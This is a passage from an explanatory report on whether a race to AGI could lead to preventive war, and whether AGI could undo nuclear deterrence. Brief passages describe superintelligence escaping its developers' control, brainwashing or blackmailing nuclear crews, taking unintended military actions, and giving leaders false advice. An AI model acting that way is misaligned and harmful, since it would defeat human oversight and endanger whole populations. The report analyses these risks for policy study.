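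Goldsmith (2021) tested the paradox on India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States using synthetic control. This method combines other pairs of states into a mixture whose record of conflict resembles that of the real pair before it went nuclear. The mixture's later record estimates what would have happened without the bomb. This is about as close as anyone has come to comparing the same states with and without a weapon. Goldsmith found only limited support for the paradox, so Kargil may reflect the particular conditions in Kashmir more than a general effect of nuclear weapons.

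States can also fight through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, and they think earlier studies reached different results partly because those studies left such conflicts out. The superpowers backed opposite sides in Vietnam and Afghanistan, for example, but a study that counts only direct fighting would record those years as peaceful.

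The security of nuclear arsenals may also affect the risk of war. An arsenal that can survive an attack and retaliate removes the enemy's reason to fire first, which makes a crisis safer. But *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which the temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the chance of conventional war, because leaders who know that any battle could quickly turn nuclear try to avoid fighting. Protecting the missiles would then make nuclear war less likely once fighting starts, but make fighting more likely to start.

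### Rarer wars and expected harm

Even if nuclear weapons have prevented several great-power wars, they may not have reduced the harm people should expect from war. The two world wars account for almost two-thirds of the great-power battle deaths in the 64 wars on Levy's list. Preventing many ordinary wars does little good if it also raises the chance of one enormous war. Goldstein suggested that 1945 might have begun an era with even fewer great-power wars, each shorter and deadlier than before.

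Suppose, with invented numbers, that without nuclear weapons a great-power war would kill 20 million people every 50 years, an average of 400,000 a year. Now suppose that nuclear weapons prevent all of these wars but leave some chance of a nuclear war that would kill 500 million.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Average deaths per year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 400,000 | 94% |
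| 0.2% | 1,000,000 | 85% |
| 1% | 5,000,000 | 44% |

Nuclear weapons save lives on average only if the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 0.08%, or one war in 1,250 years. The peace since 1945 cannot show whether the real risk is above or below that threshold, because 81 years without a nuclear war would be unsurprising in every row of the table. Someone could accept that nuclear weapons have made great-power war much rarer and still reasonably think the world would be safer without them.

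A better estimate would require knowing how often a crisis or small war between nuclear powers escalates. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that scholars study how wars begin but have hardly studied how they escalate. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. That may have been far too high, but if the chance of nuclear war that October was only one in ten, and there was no risk on any other day since 1945, the average risk would still be about 0.12% a year, which is above the line.

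## The argument that AGI would give states an unusual reason for war

Nuclear weapons give great powers a strong reason not to attack each other. Some writers think the approach of AGI could give them a stronger reason to attack, because a state that expects a rival to become overwhelmingly powerful may decide that waiting is more dangerous than fighting. These writers apply the logic of preventive war to a technology that companies are still developing. Their argument has six premises:

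1. The first state to get AGI would gain a very large advantage over its rivals.
2. The advantage would come quickly.
3. The lead would last.
4. Rivals would see it coming.
5. Rivals could stop it by force at a cost they could bear.
6. The leading state could not convince them that it would not exploit its lead.

If any premise is false, the case for attacking is much weaker. A state that expects to catch up within two years has less to fear from falling behind, and one that trusts the leader has little to gain from a war. If the six premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, there would be only about a 12% chance that all of them were true. They are not independent, however, since a faster breakthrough would probably also be harder to catch up with. Leaders act on what they believe, so a state could go to war even if one of the premises was false.

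### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was an early advocate of the first few premises. Rendall and colleagues cite his June 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, for the idea that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States and its allies had to reach it first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a fuller version of this argument. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. The paper distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those,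 and its rivals would be at its mercy. The paper adds that a state might lose control of its own superintelligence, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop a state's superintelligence project whether they expected it to succeed or to go wrong.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman use similar premises to argue against racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then that advantage makes a race attractive but also gives rivals a reason to fight.

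Rendall and colleagues are more cautious. They see several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI, but think one might if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### How large, fast and lasting the advantage would be

People who expect a fast shift in power usually expect AI to take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. They point out that even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Rendall and colleagues think the process may already have begun, given that coding agents now do so much AI engineering.

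Suppose one state starts such a process six months before its rival and, in that time, makes as much progress as would once have taken five years. If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, it will still be six months behind, a gap equal to five years of progress at the old pace. Whether that gap matters depends on what the leader can do with the technology in six months.

Many security specialists think AGI could do fairly little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too complicated and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Where AI does help, people still have to test the discoveries and manufacture the products, which can take years. *Superpowers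 and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives.

This objection works well for ships and missiles, which take years to build, but less well for software, because a state could use a new cyberweapon almost as soon as it had one. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. If they are right, slow adoption would delay the shift in power but might not make it much smaller. The delay would still give rivals time to arm, copy the technology or negotiate.

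Even a very large advantage from AGI may also not be decisive against a nuclear power. Patell and Guest point out that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level the leading state could accept, and that this would require many difficult technical conditions to hold. If AGI brought only subnuclear dominance, rivals would lose influence but could still deter an attack on their survival, so they would have much less reason to risk a nuclear war to prevent that dominance.

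Espionage could shorten the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a spy could get into most AI companies with a single unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or the iPhone. If so, a rival might be able to steal an advanced system instead of attacking it. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. But a state that steals a system also needs enough chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on the number of advanced chips a state has as well as the quality of its AI, so a state with ten times as many chips might keep much of its lead even after a theft.

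### Whether rivals would see it coming

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that China is likely to follow American AI closely, because it has capable spies and American projects probably lack the security to keep them out. But the paper adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might notice the danger late.

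Even an attentive rival would struggle to judge how close an AGI project was to success. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that AGI development happens in commercial clouds, which makes it much harder to monitor than a nuclear program. A government might also refuse to believe its own analysts. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this will get harder as AI improves.

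Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites would easily find at least one kind of project, in which the United States gathered its chips and best researchers at a secret site in the desert. A rival might also mistake a company's project for a government one. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as part of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

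Secrecy would not necessarily make an attack less likely. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a state that cannot see what its rival is building may attack on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq. A government would be in a similar position if it could not tell whether a rival's data center was training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

### Whether force could stop a rival's project

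Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could disable a project fairly easily, and that this could help keep the peace. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If every state knows that its rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance, they argue, no state will dare to make one. The sabotage could escalate in steps:

- Spies learn how the project works and who works on it.
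- Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the AI's training, much as the Stuxnet worm secretly damaged Iran's enrichment program.
- Hackers openly attack data centers or the power plants that supply them.
- Missiles or bombs destroy the data centers.
- The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state could try to protect its data centers by burying them, but hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

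Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticize this plan. As Mazarr summarizes their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could also prevent the attack. They warn that the plan could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that it reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which worked because neither side could gain by striking first.

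Part of this disagreement is about what an AGI project would look like. Missiles could probably wreck a single giant campus, but not a project spread over hundreds of sites. The two camps therefore give opposite advice. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their data centers exposed and agree not to fortify them, while Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and hardened data centers with spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient.

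The earlier example of a secret weapons program suggests that which advice would work depends on whether rivals can see what a project is doing. If they can, leaving projects open to attack can deter a state from starting a dangerous one. If they cannot, making attacks easier leads to more attacks on harmless projects. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. Their plan depends heavily on whether such inspections would work.

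Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would openly attack an American or Chinese data center, partly because that would mean attacking a nuclear power. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. The Cuban example only partly supports their argument, because Kennedy chose a blockade over bombing the missile sites.

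Secret sabotage would be less dangerous, since the victim might blame a software fault or choose to keep quiet. But it might achieve less. If each attack delayed a rival by only a few months, the state would have to keep repeating it, with a greater chance of getting caught each time.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Let V be what a state gains from a successful nuclear first strike, π the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage the state suffers if it fails, and I a cost it pays either way. The strike is worthwhile only if

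V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020. If D doubles, the prize has to be worth more than 2,020, so greater danger makes a state more cautious. In the model's AGI race, however, greater danger does not deter any state from deploying AGI, because a state that holds back does not make a catastrophe less likely if its rival can still cause one.

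The result depends on the assumption that nobody could retaliate against the state that got AGI first. It also concerns the decision to deploy AGI, not the decision to bomb a rival's project. A state that bombed a project before either side had AGI would still have to fear ordinary nuclear retaliation, so the formula for the nuclear standoff would be the better guide to that decision.

### Why war may be likelier to keep a monopoly than to prevent one

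Burdette and Demelash examined the risk of preventive war over AGI for RAND, and later revised the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an AI newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its main findings. Four variables matter most:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive actions would work
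- what those actions would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to keep its lead. Leaders would also have to believe that they could use force without starting a general war that might destroy them. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies.

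An analysis of three scenarios for how these pressures might lead to military action concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

The two-period bargaining example suggests one reason for this difference. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and compare a state about to lose its monopoly on AGI with a state about to fall behind.

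| | Chance of winning now | Chance later | Payoff from war now | Most it can get from peace | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a monopoly on AGI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | Attacks |
| State about to fall behind | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Settles |

Both states expect their chance of winning to fall by 40 percentage points. But the state with the AGI monopoly would probably win a war now, while the other would have an even chance. The state with AGI would also know much more about what the technology could do, while the other would have to start a war based on a prediction.

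If each side lost 0.2 by fighting, even the state with the monopoly would settle, so the threat of nuclear retaliation might still prevent this kind of war. The United States also did not go to war to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1945, but it had few bombs and misjudged how soon the monopoly would end. A state with AGI might better predict when its monopoly would end and have more usable power.

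Some American analysts already discuss using force to prevent a Chinese monopoly on AGI. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that policymakers rehearse when and how Washington might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI project. Stokes thinks Washington should consider even strikes on Chinese data centers if China were close to developing AGI first.

Clark concludes from the RAND study that telling leaders how powerful AGI could be may help them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack if they believe it. On the likelihood of preventive war over AI, Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range of views, and Burdette and the other RAND researchers at the low end.

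### Six routes from AI to war

Preventive war is one of six routes from AI to war that Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The table uses RAND's summary of the routes and adds how each would fit the bargaining model.

| Route | How it could lead to war | Place in the bargaining model |
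|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | A state that has gained strength sees new chances for aggression | Raises one side's chance of winning |
| Preventive war | A state attacks to stop a rival's gains | Makes promises about the future hard to believe |
| Cheaper aggression | AI reduces the human and material costs of fighting | Narrows the bargaining range |
| Upheaval at home | Leaders use a foreign conflict to deflect public anger | Gives leaders a private benefit from war |
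| Accidents | AI takes a military action that nobody intended | Starts or worsens a crisis without a decision to fight |
| Bad advice | AI gives leaders false or very hawkish advice | Leads to mistaken estimates of the odds |

The four researchers doubt that any of these routes would lead directly to a major war, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further. This is a reasonable reading of the record since 1945. But nuclear deterrence has been one of the main restraints on war in that period, so the conclusion would be much weaker if AGI could undo that deterrence.

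Several small risks can also add up. If each route raised the yearly chance of a great-power war by 0.1 percentage points, each would look unlikely to cause a war, but together they would raise the chance of one over ten years by about 6 percentage points.

### How a leading state might reassure its rivals

Rivals would have much less reason to attack if they believed that the leader would not exploit AGI. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja say that states cannot trust each other that much. Patell and Guest think this is too pessimistic, and ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" other countries, by which they mean threatening their survival.

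They describe two obstacles. The first is that a promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed, and a penalty that would deter the United States today might do little to deter a country with AGI. The second is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and overwhelming power may make even the same leaders more aggressive.

The simplest way for a country to reassure a rival is to make a public promise. Breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but suppose an aggressive government would gain 1,000 from dominating the rival and lose only 50 from breaking its word. It would make the promise, wait until it had AGI, and then break it. Voters might not even punish a leader for lying to a foreign adversary if the lie seemed to benefit their own country.

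A peaceful government could not prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend at least as much. Both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding one because it plans to dominate its rivals later.

A deposit could work better. The United States might place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. This would give even an aggressive government a reason to keep its word. But the deposit would have to be worth more than world domination, and assets that are valuable today might soon be small compared with the wealth of an economy growing rapidly with AGI.

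The most ambitious option is to make trampling impossible. American developers could build AI that lacked certain dangerous abilities or refused to use them against other countries. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, and they list several difficulties:

- Developers cannot yet make AI refuse forbidden requests reliably.
- Rivals would have to verify both that the systems they knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones.
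- An AI that could only do ordinary research might still invent something that an army could use.
- Each AI would have to pass the same limits on to any successor it helped build, which could make harmful mistakes permanent.

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining weaker measures. The United States could hold regular talks with its rivals, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, and make those rules hard to remove. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's coauthors, warns that a race would leave less time to reach agreements.

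Even weak measures could be enough to prevent an attack, because rivals would be uncertain. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, and a 40% chance that Washington would then use it to dominate China. The chance of American domination is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. Suppose also that a preventive attack would remove this danger but carry a 5% chance of a nuclear war that Beijing considers equally bad. Beijing would do better to attack. If American reassurance cut the 40% estimate to 20%, the danger would fall to 3%, and Beijing would do better to wait.

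Reassurance fails if rivals are sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. In the same example, Beijing would face a danger of almost 100%, and even a small remaining doubt about American restraint would outweigh the 5% risk of attacking. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not be enough in that case. They add that if rivals expect the American lead to be temporary, the United States would need to show restraint only until those rivals caught up.

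### What is new about AGI

Most of the six premises have applied to an earlier technology, at least in part. The atomic bomb gave the United States a large, sudden advantage, the Soviet Union knew about it, and officials in several countries considered using force against nuclear programs. But the lead did not last, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. The difficulty of promising restraint is part of every preventive war that fits the bargaining model, whatever technology makes the rising state stronger.

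Unlike earlier military technologies, AGI might speed up its own development. Having an atomic bomb did little to help a state design the next one, but an AI that did research could help build its successor. Power would then shift faster than leaders have ever seen, unless chips, factories or experiments slowed AI development.

AGI might also remove the protection that nuclear weapons give a declining great power. Russia's economy is much smaller than America's, but Russia does not have to fear conquest, because it can retaliate. If AGI could make retaliation impossible, even a state with thousands of warheads might have reason to fear falling behind. That fear would make it more tempting to attack before a rival had AGI, but the attacker would still face that rival's nuclear weapons.

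The danger of losing control of AI has almost no precedent. Before the first atomic test, some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of losing control of more than one in ten. A rival that expected the leader to lose control would have a reason to attack even if it fully trusted the leader's intentions. But losing control would also hurt the leader, so both states would have an interest in slowing down. They do not share that interest when one side's gain in power is the other's loss.

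## Whether AGI could undo nuclear deterrence

The danger of falling behind in AGI depends on what the leading state could do to a nuclear-armed rival. If the rival could still destroy the leading state's cities, the leading state could not safely invade, and the rival would have much less reason to start a war to stop the AGI project. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would probably not bring the sudden military leap that people fear.

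AGI could make a country enormously richer, but wealth does little to overcome a nuclear deterrent. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's wealth, yet cannot force it to concede on the issues it cares about most.

The threat of retaliation also discourages preventive war, since under Powell's rule no power shift is worth fighting over if the war would be ruinous enough. If AGI weakened that threat, an otherwise harmless power shift could lead to war.

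A state could escape retaliation by destroying or disabling a rival's nuclear forces before they fired, or by stopping nearly all the missiles in flight. Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state do either reliably.

### Destroying every weapon

A disarming first strike has to hit silos, bombers, submarines and mobile launchers at almost the same moment. Suppose the target has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker will destroy all 110 only about a third of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, at least one survives about 10% of the time, and according to Winter-Levy one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice, failures would also tend to happen together, because a decoy that fools one satellite will probably fool the others.

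Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide underwater. Forecasts differ on how long this will last. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) predicted that missile submarines would probably lose their present advantages within 30 years. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) improves detection, and that it does so gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

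Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years, partly because of geography. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, so they stay close to home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. New sensors are easier to install and maintain in a country's own waters than across a distant ocean, so they should help protect these submarines more than they help an enemy hunt them. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them with, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

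The strongest argument that AGI could undo nuclear deterrence is that it could make tracking submarines affordable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford huge fleets of radar and laser satellites to search for submarines. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and some lasers can detect a submarine up to 200 meters down in clear weather. Once a satellite had found a submarine, underwater drones would follow it.

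This plan would be hard to carry out even with unlimited money. More satellites don't help much when the signal is too faint, and Sanchez found no real gain from sensors in space. The drones would have to follow Russian and Chinese submarines through heavily defended waters, and Winter-Levy says that most such drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the great powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

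Mobile launchers, which Russia and China use, are probably more exposed, because AI is good at finding a familiar shape in large numbers of satellite images. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometers an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers. If the last sighting is 20 minutes old when the warheads land, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of where it was seen, and the attacker needs more than 44 warheads to cover the area. If the sighting is two minutes old, the launcher is within 2 kilometers of that spot, and one warhead is enough.

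The same arithmetic helps the hiding side, since a launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in. On 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described cheap countermeasures such as hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks, and moving at night or under cloud. In a crisis, a state could also shoot down the satellites. Most of these measures do not require AI as good as the attacker's.

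An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some states have command bunkers 700 meters underground. Even a successful attack on communications might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority to local commanders if Moscow stopped responding, though *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes disagreement about whether it was ever fully deployed.

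A first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real command network without risking discovery, or practice sinking every enemy submarine at once. It could run simulations, but their accuracy would depend on how well it knew the other side's secrets, so Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success. Lalwani asks how a president would react if told that an AI knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To order a strike, the president would have to risk American cities on a system that had never done this before.

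### What more data cannot settle

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that no computer can be relied on to combine data from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. People who expect AI to expose hidden weapons often imagine it doing this. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. To decide which reports to ignore, the analyst needs a theory of which sources are reliable, and any evidence for that theory may also be unreliable.

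Geist's other reason is the amount of computation required. If sensors pick up 30 objects and each could be a launcher or a decoy, there are 2³⁰ possible pictures of the battlefield, or about a billion. With 60 objects, there are about a billion billion. More data rules out some possibilities but also gives the computer more to check. In the worst case, the work grows faster than any state can add computing power, and the answer comes too late for a general to use.

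Lin, who admires the book, points out that this result applies to the worst case, and most real battles may be easier. A computer can also often find a nearly correct answer with much less computation. Both points matter for ordinary warfare but less for a disarming strike, because a nearly correct answer might miss a submarine, and the hiding side will do its best to create a worst case.

Bad data is probably the more lasting obstacle, because more computing power does not remove it. For example, a faster algorithm still cannot distinguish a submarine's sound from a perfect recording of it.

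Hidden forces can also make themselves harder to predict by choosing their moves at random. In an example from Fearon, a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, so an enemy's AGI can only guess the choice until the order goes out. A submarine captain could choose a course the same way.

### Stopping the missiles

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defense has to detect it, work out where it is going, tell the warheads from the decoys, and hit the warheads while they travel at around 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help with all of this, but it would need reliable data on what decoys look like to recognize them, and rivals would hide or falsify that data in their missile tests.

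The United States is developing a national missile defense called Golden Dome, which may include interceptors in orbit. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) conclude that orbital interceptors would be expensive and brittle, that Russia and China could easily counter them, and that building them would encourage dangerous responses.

The economics of missile defense have favored the attacker. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. This would be a hundredfold cut, and a tenfold cut would only make the two prices equal.

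Even a tenfold cut in costs may be hard to achieve. Pimpale looks at two rocket companies that spend 28–48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21–22% on administration. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still spend 31–51% of what they spend now. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of making the rockets. Pimpale argues that it could remove some of that cost, because parts are expensive mainly due to the engineering and testing behind them. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

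Pimpale also notes that a first strike and a missile defense could work together, so neither would have to be perfect. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, a first strike destroys 90% of them, and the defense stops 90% of the rest. On average, only three would get through. But if each of the 300 has an independent 1% chance of reaching its target, there is only about a 5% chance that none gets through.

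A rival could also deliver nuclear bombs without ballistic missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and Fearon thinks American missile defense is part of the reason. A state could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities in peacetime, perhaps with illegal drugs, which get through despite huge efforts to stop them. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled hidden drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Anyone who wanted complete safety from retaliation would have to stop all of these methods. But hiding bombs in foreign cities would create serious dangers, since someone might find one, steal it or set it off by mistake.

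### Conventional battles

Even if nuclear deterrence survives, AGI could decide fights over less important territory. Fearon guesses that it would favor defenders, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground, where better targeting would make them easier to hit. He also expects AGI to make military systems easier to hack. A commander whose equipment failed might not know whether an enemy had caused the fault, and would have less confidence in complicated plans. If both sides had this problem, both would have a reason not to start a war.

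If only one side had AGI, it might be able to disable its enemy's communications while keeping its own secure. This would give it a large advantage, at least for a while, though Fearon does not know whether it is realistic. China might use better targeting to destroy American bases and ships in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon advises protecting conventional forces in the same way as nuclear ones, by moving and hiding them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette 2026), similarly recommends that the American military use AI to support deception and large numbers of weapons.

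It is hard to say which side stronger defenses would favor in a war over Taiwan. A Chinese invasion fleet would be exposed to Taiwan's missiles as it crossed the strait, but an American fleet coming to help would be exposed to China's as it crossed the Pacific. Better targeting would make both journeys more dangerous, which might make Taiwan harder to invade but easier to blockade.

### Whether these limits would hold for a superintelligence

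Nearly all of this reasoning relies on current knowledge of sensors, oceans and rockets. Rendall and colleagues object that a superintelligence might not be limited to that knowledge. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that it would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". On this view, people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas who correctly judge that no human could outwrestle them but never think of guns.

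A superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence without finding any submarines. It might, for example, turn the crews against their government or sabotage the parts that go into the missiles. Fearon concedes part of this. He does not know what anyone could do if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a country's nuclear forces, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not then be among the five biggest problems.

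Fearon answers that discussion becomes pointless if people are free to credit AGI with any power that physics allows. He compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If such powers were coming, he argues, racing for them would make no sense, because no government could be trusted with them, including one's own. The only rational policy would be to destroy all such research worldwide, by force if necessary.

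This is a good argument against basing policy on unlimited powers, but it does not show that AGI will lack them. The gorilla comparison similarly gives a reason to doubt any confident forecast, but no reason to think that disarming a nuclear power is likely. A rival would probably also have advanced AI, even if it was a year behind, and hiding weapons is often easier than finding them. At most, the two arguments support less confidence in deterrence over the long run than studies of today's sensors suggest.

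### Whether rivals could adapt in time

A countermeasure works only if a state adopts it in time. Netting and decoys might take weeks or months, but a new class of submarine takes many years. Winter-Levy therefore thinks the main question is whether AI turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt during parts of the Cold War. Its submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was quite good at tracking them, but never good enough to risk a disarming strike.

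The kind of breakthrough also affects how much warning a rival gets. Thousands of new interceptors or ocean sensors would be visible long before they were ready. But a state might use AI to learn much more from data it already collects, and its rivals might not know anything had changed.

The leading state would also face delays, because its military would have to test the new system, rewrite its plans and persuade political leaders to trust the technology. A fast breakthrough in AI would not shorten all these steps equally, so the period in which a rival was defenseless might be brief or never come.

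### What each outcome would mean for the risk of war

If deterrence holds, a lead in AGI gives a state more wealth and influence, and perhaps victories in minor conflicts, but not the power to conquer a nuclear rival. The case for preventive war is then weak, because a state that has fallen behind can still resist on matters it considers vital, by threatening nuclear war if necessary.

If deterrence weakens for some years, a crisis becomes more dangerous, because a state that would lose less by striking first can justify a strike with less certainty that an attack is coming. Suppose the stronger state would lose 20 cities if its rival attacked first and 18 if it struck first itself. It should wait unless it is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If AGI cut the loss from striking first to two cities, the threshold would fall to 10%.

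Strategists disagree about whether leaders think this way. According to Winter-Levy, most academics believe that losing even a few cities would be so terrible that a partly successful strike has no real value. American policy, however, has long assumed a big difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely even if it becomes more likely to succeed, and worries more about fear on both sides in an intense crisis.

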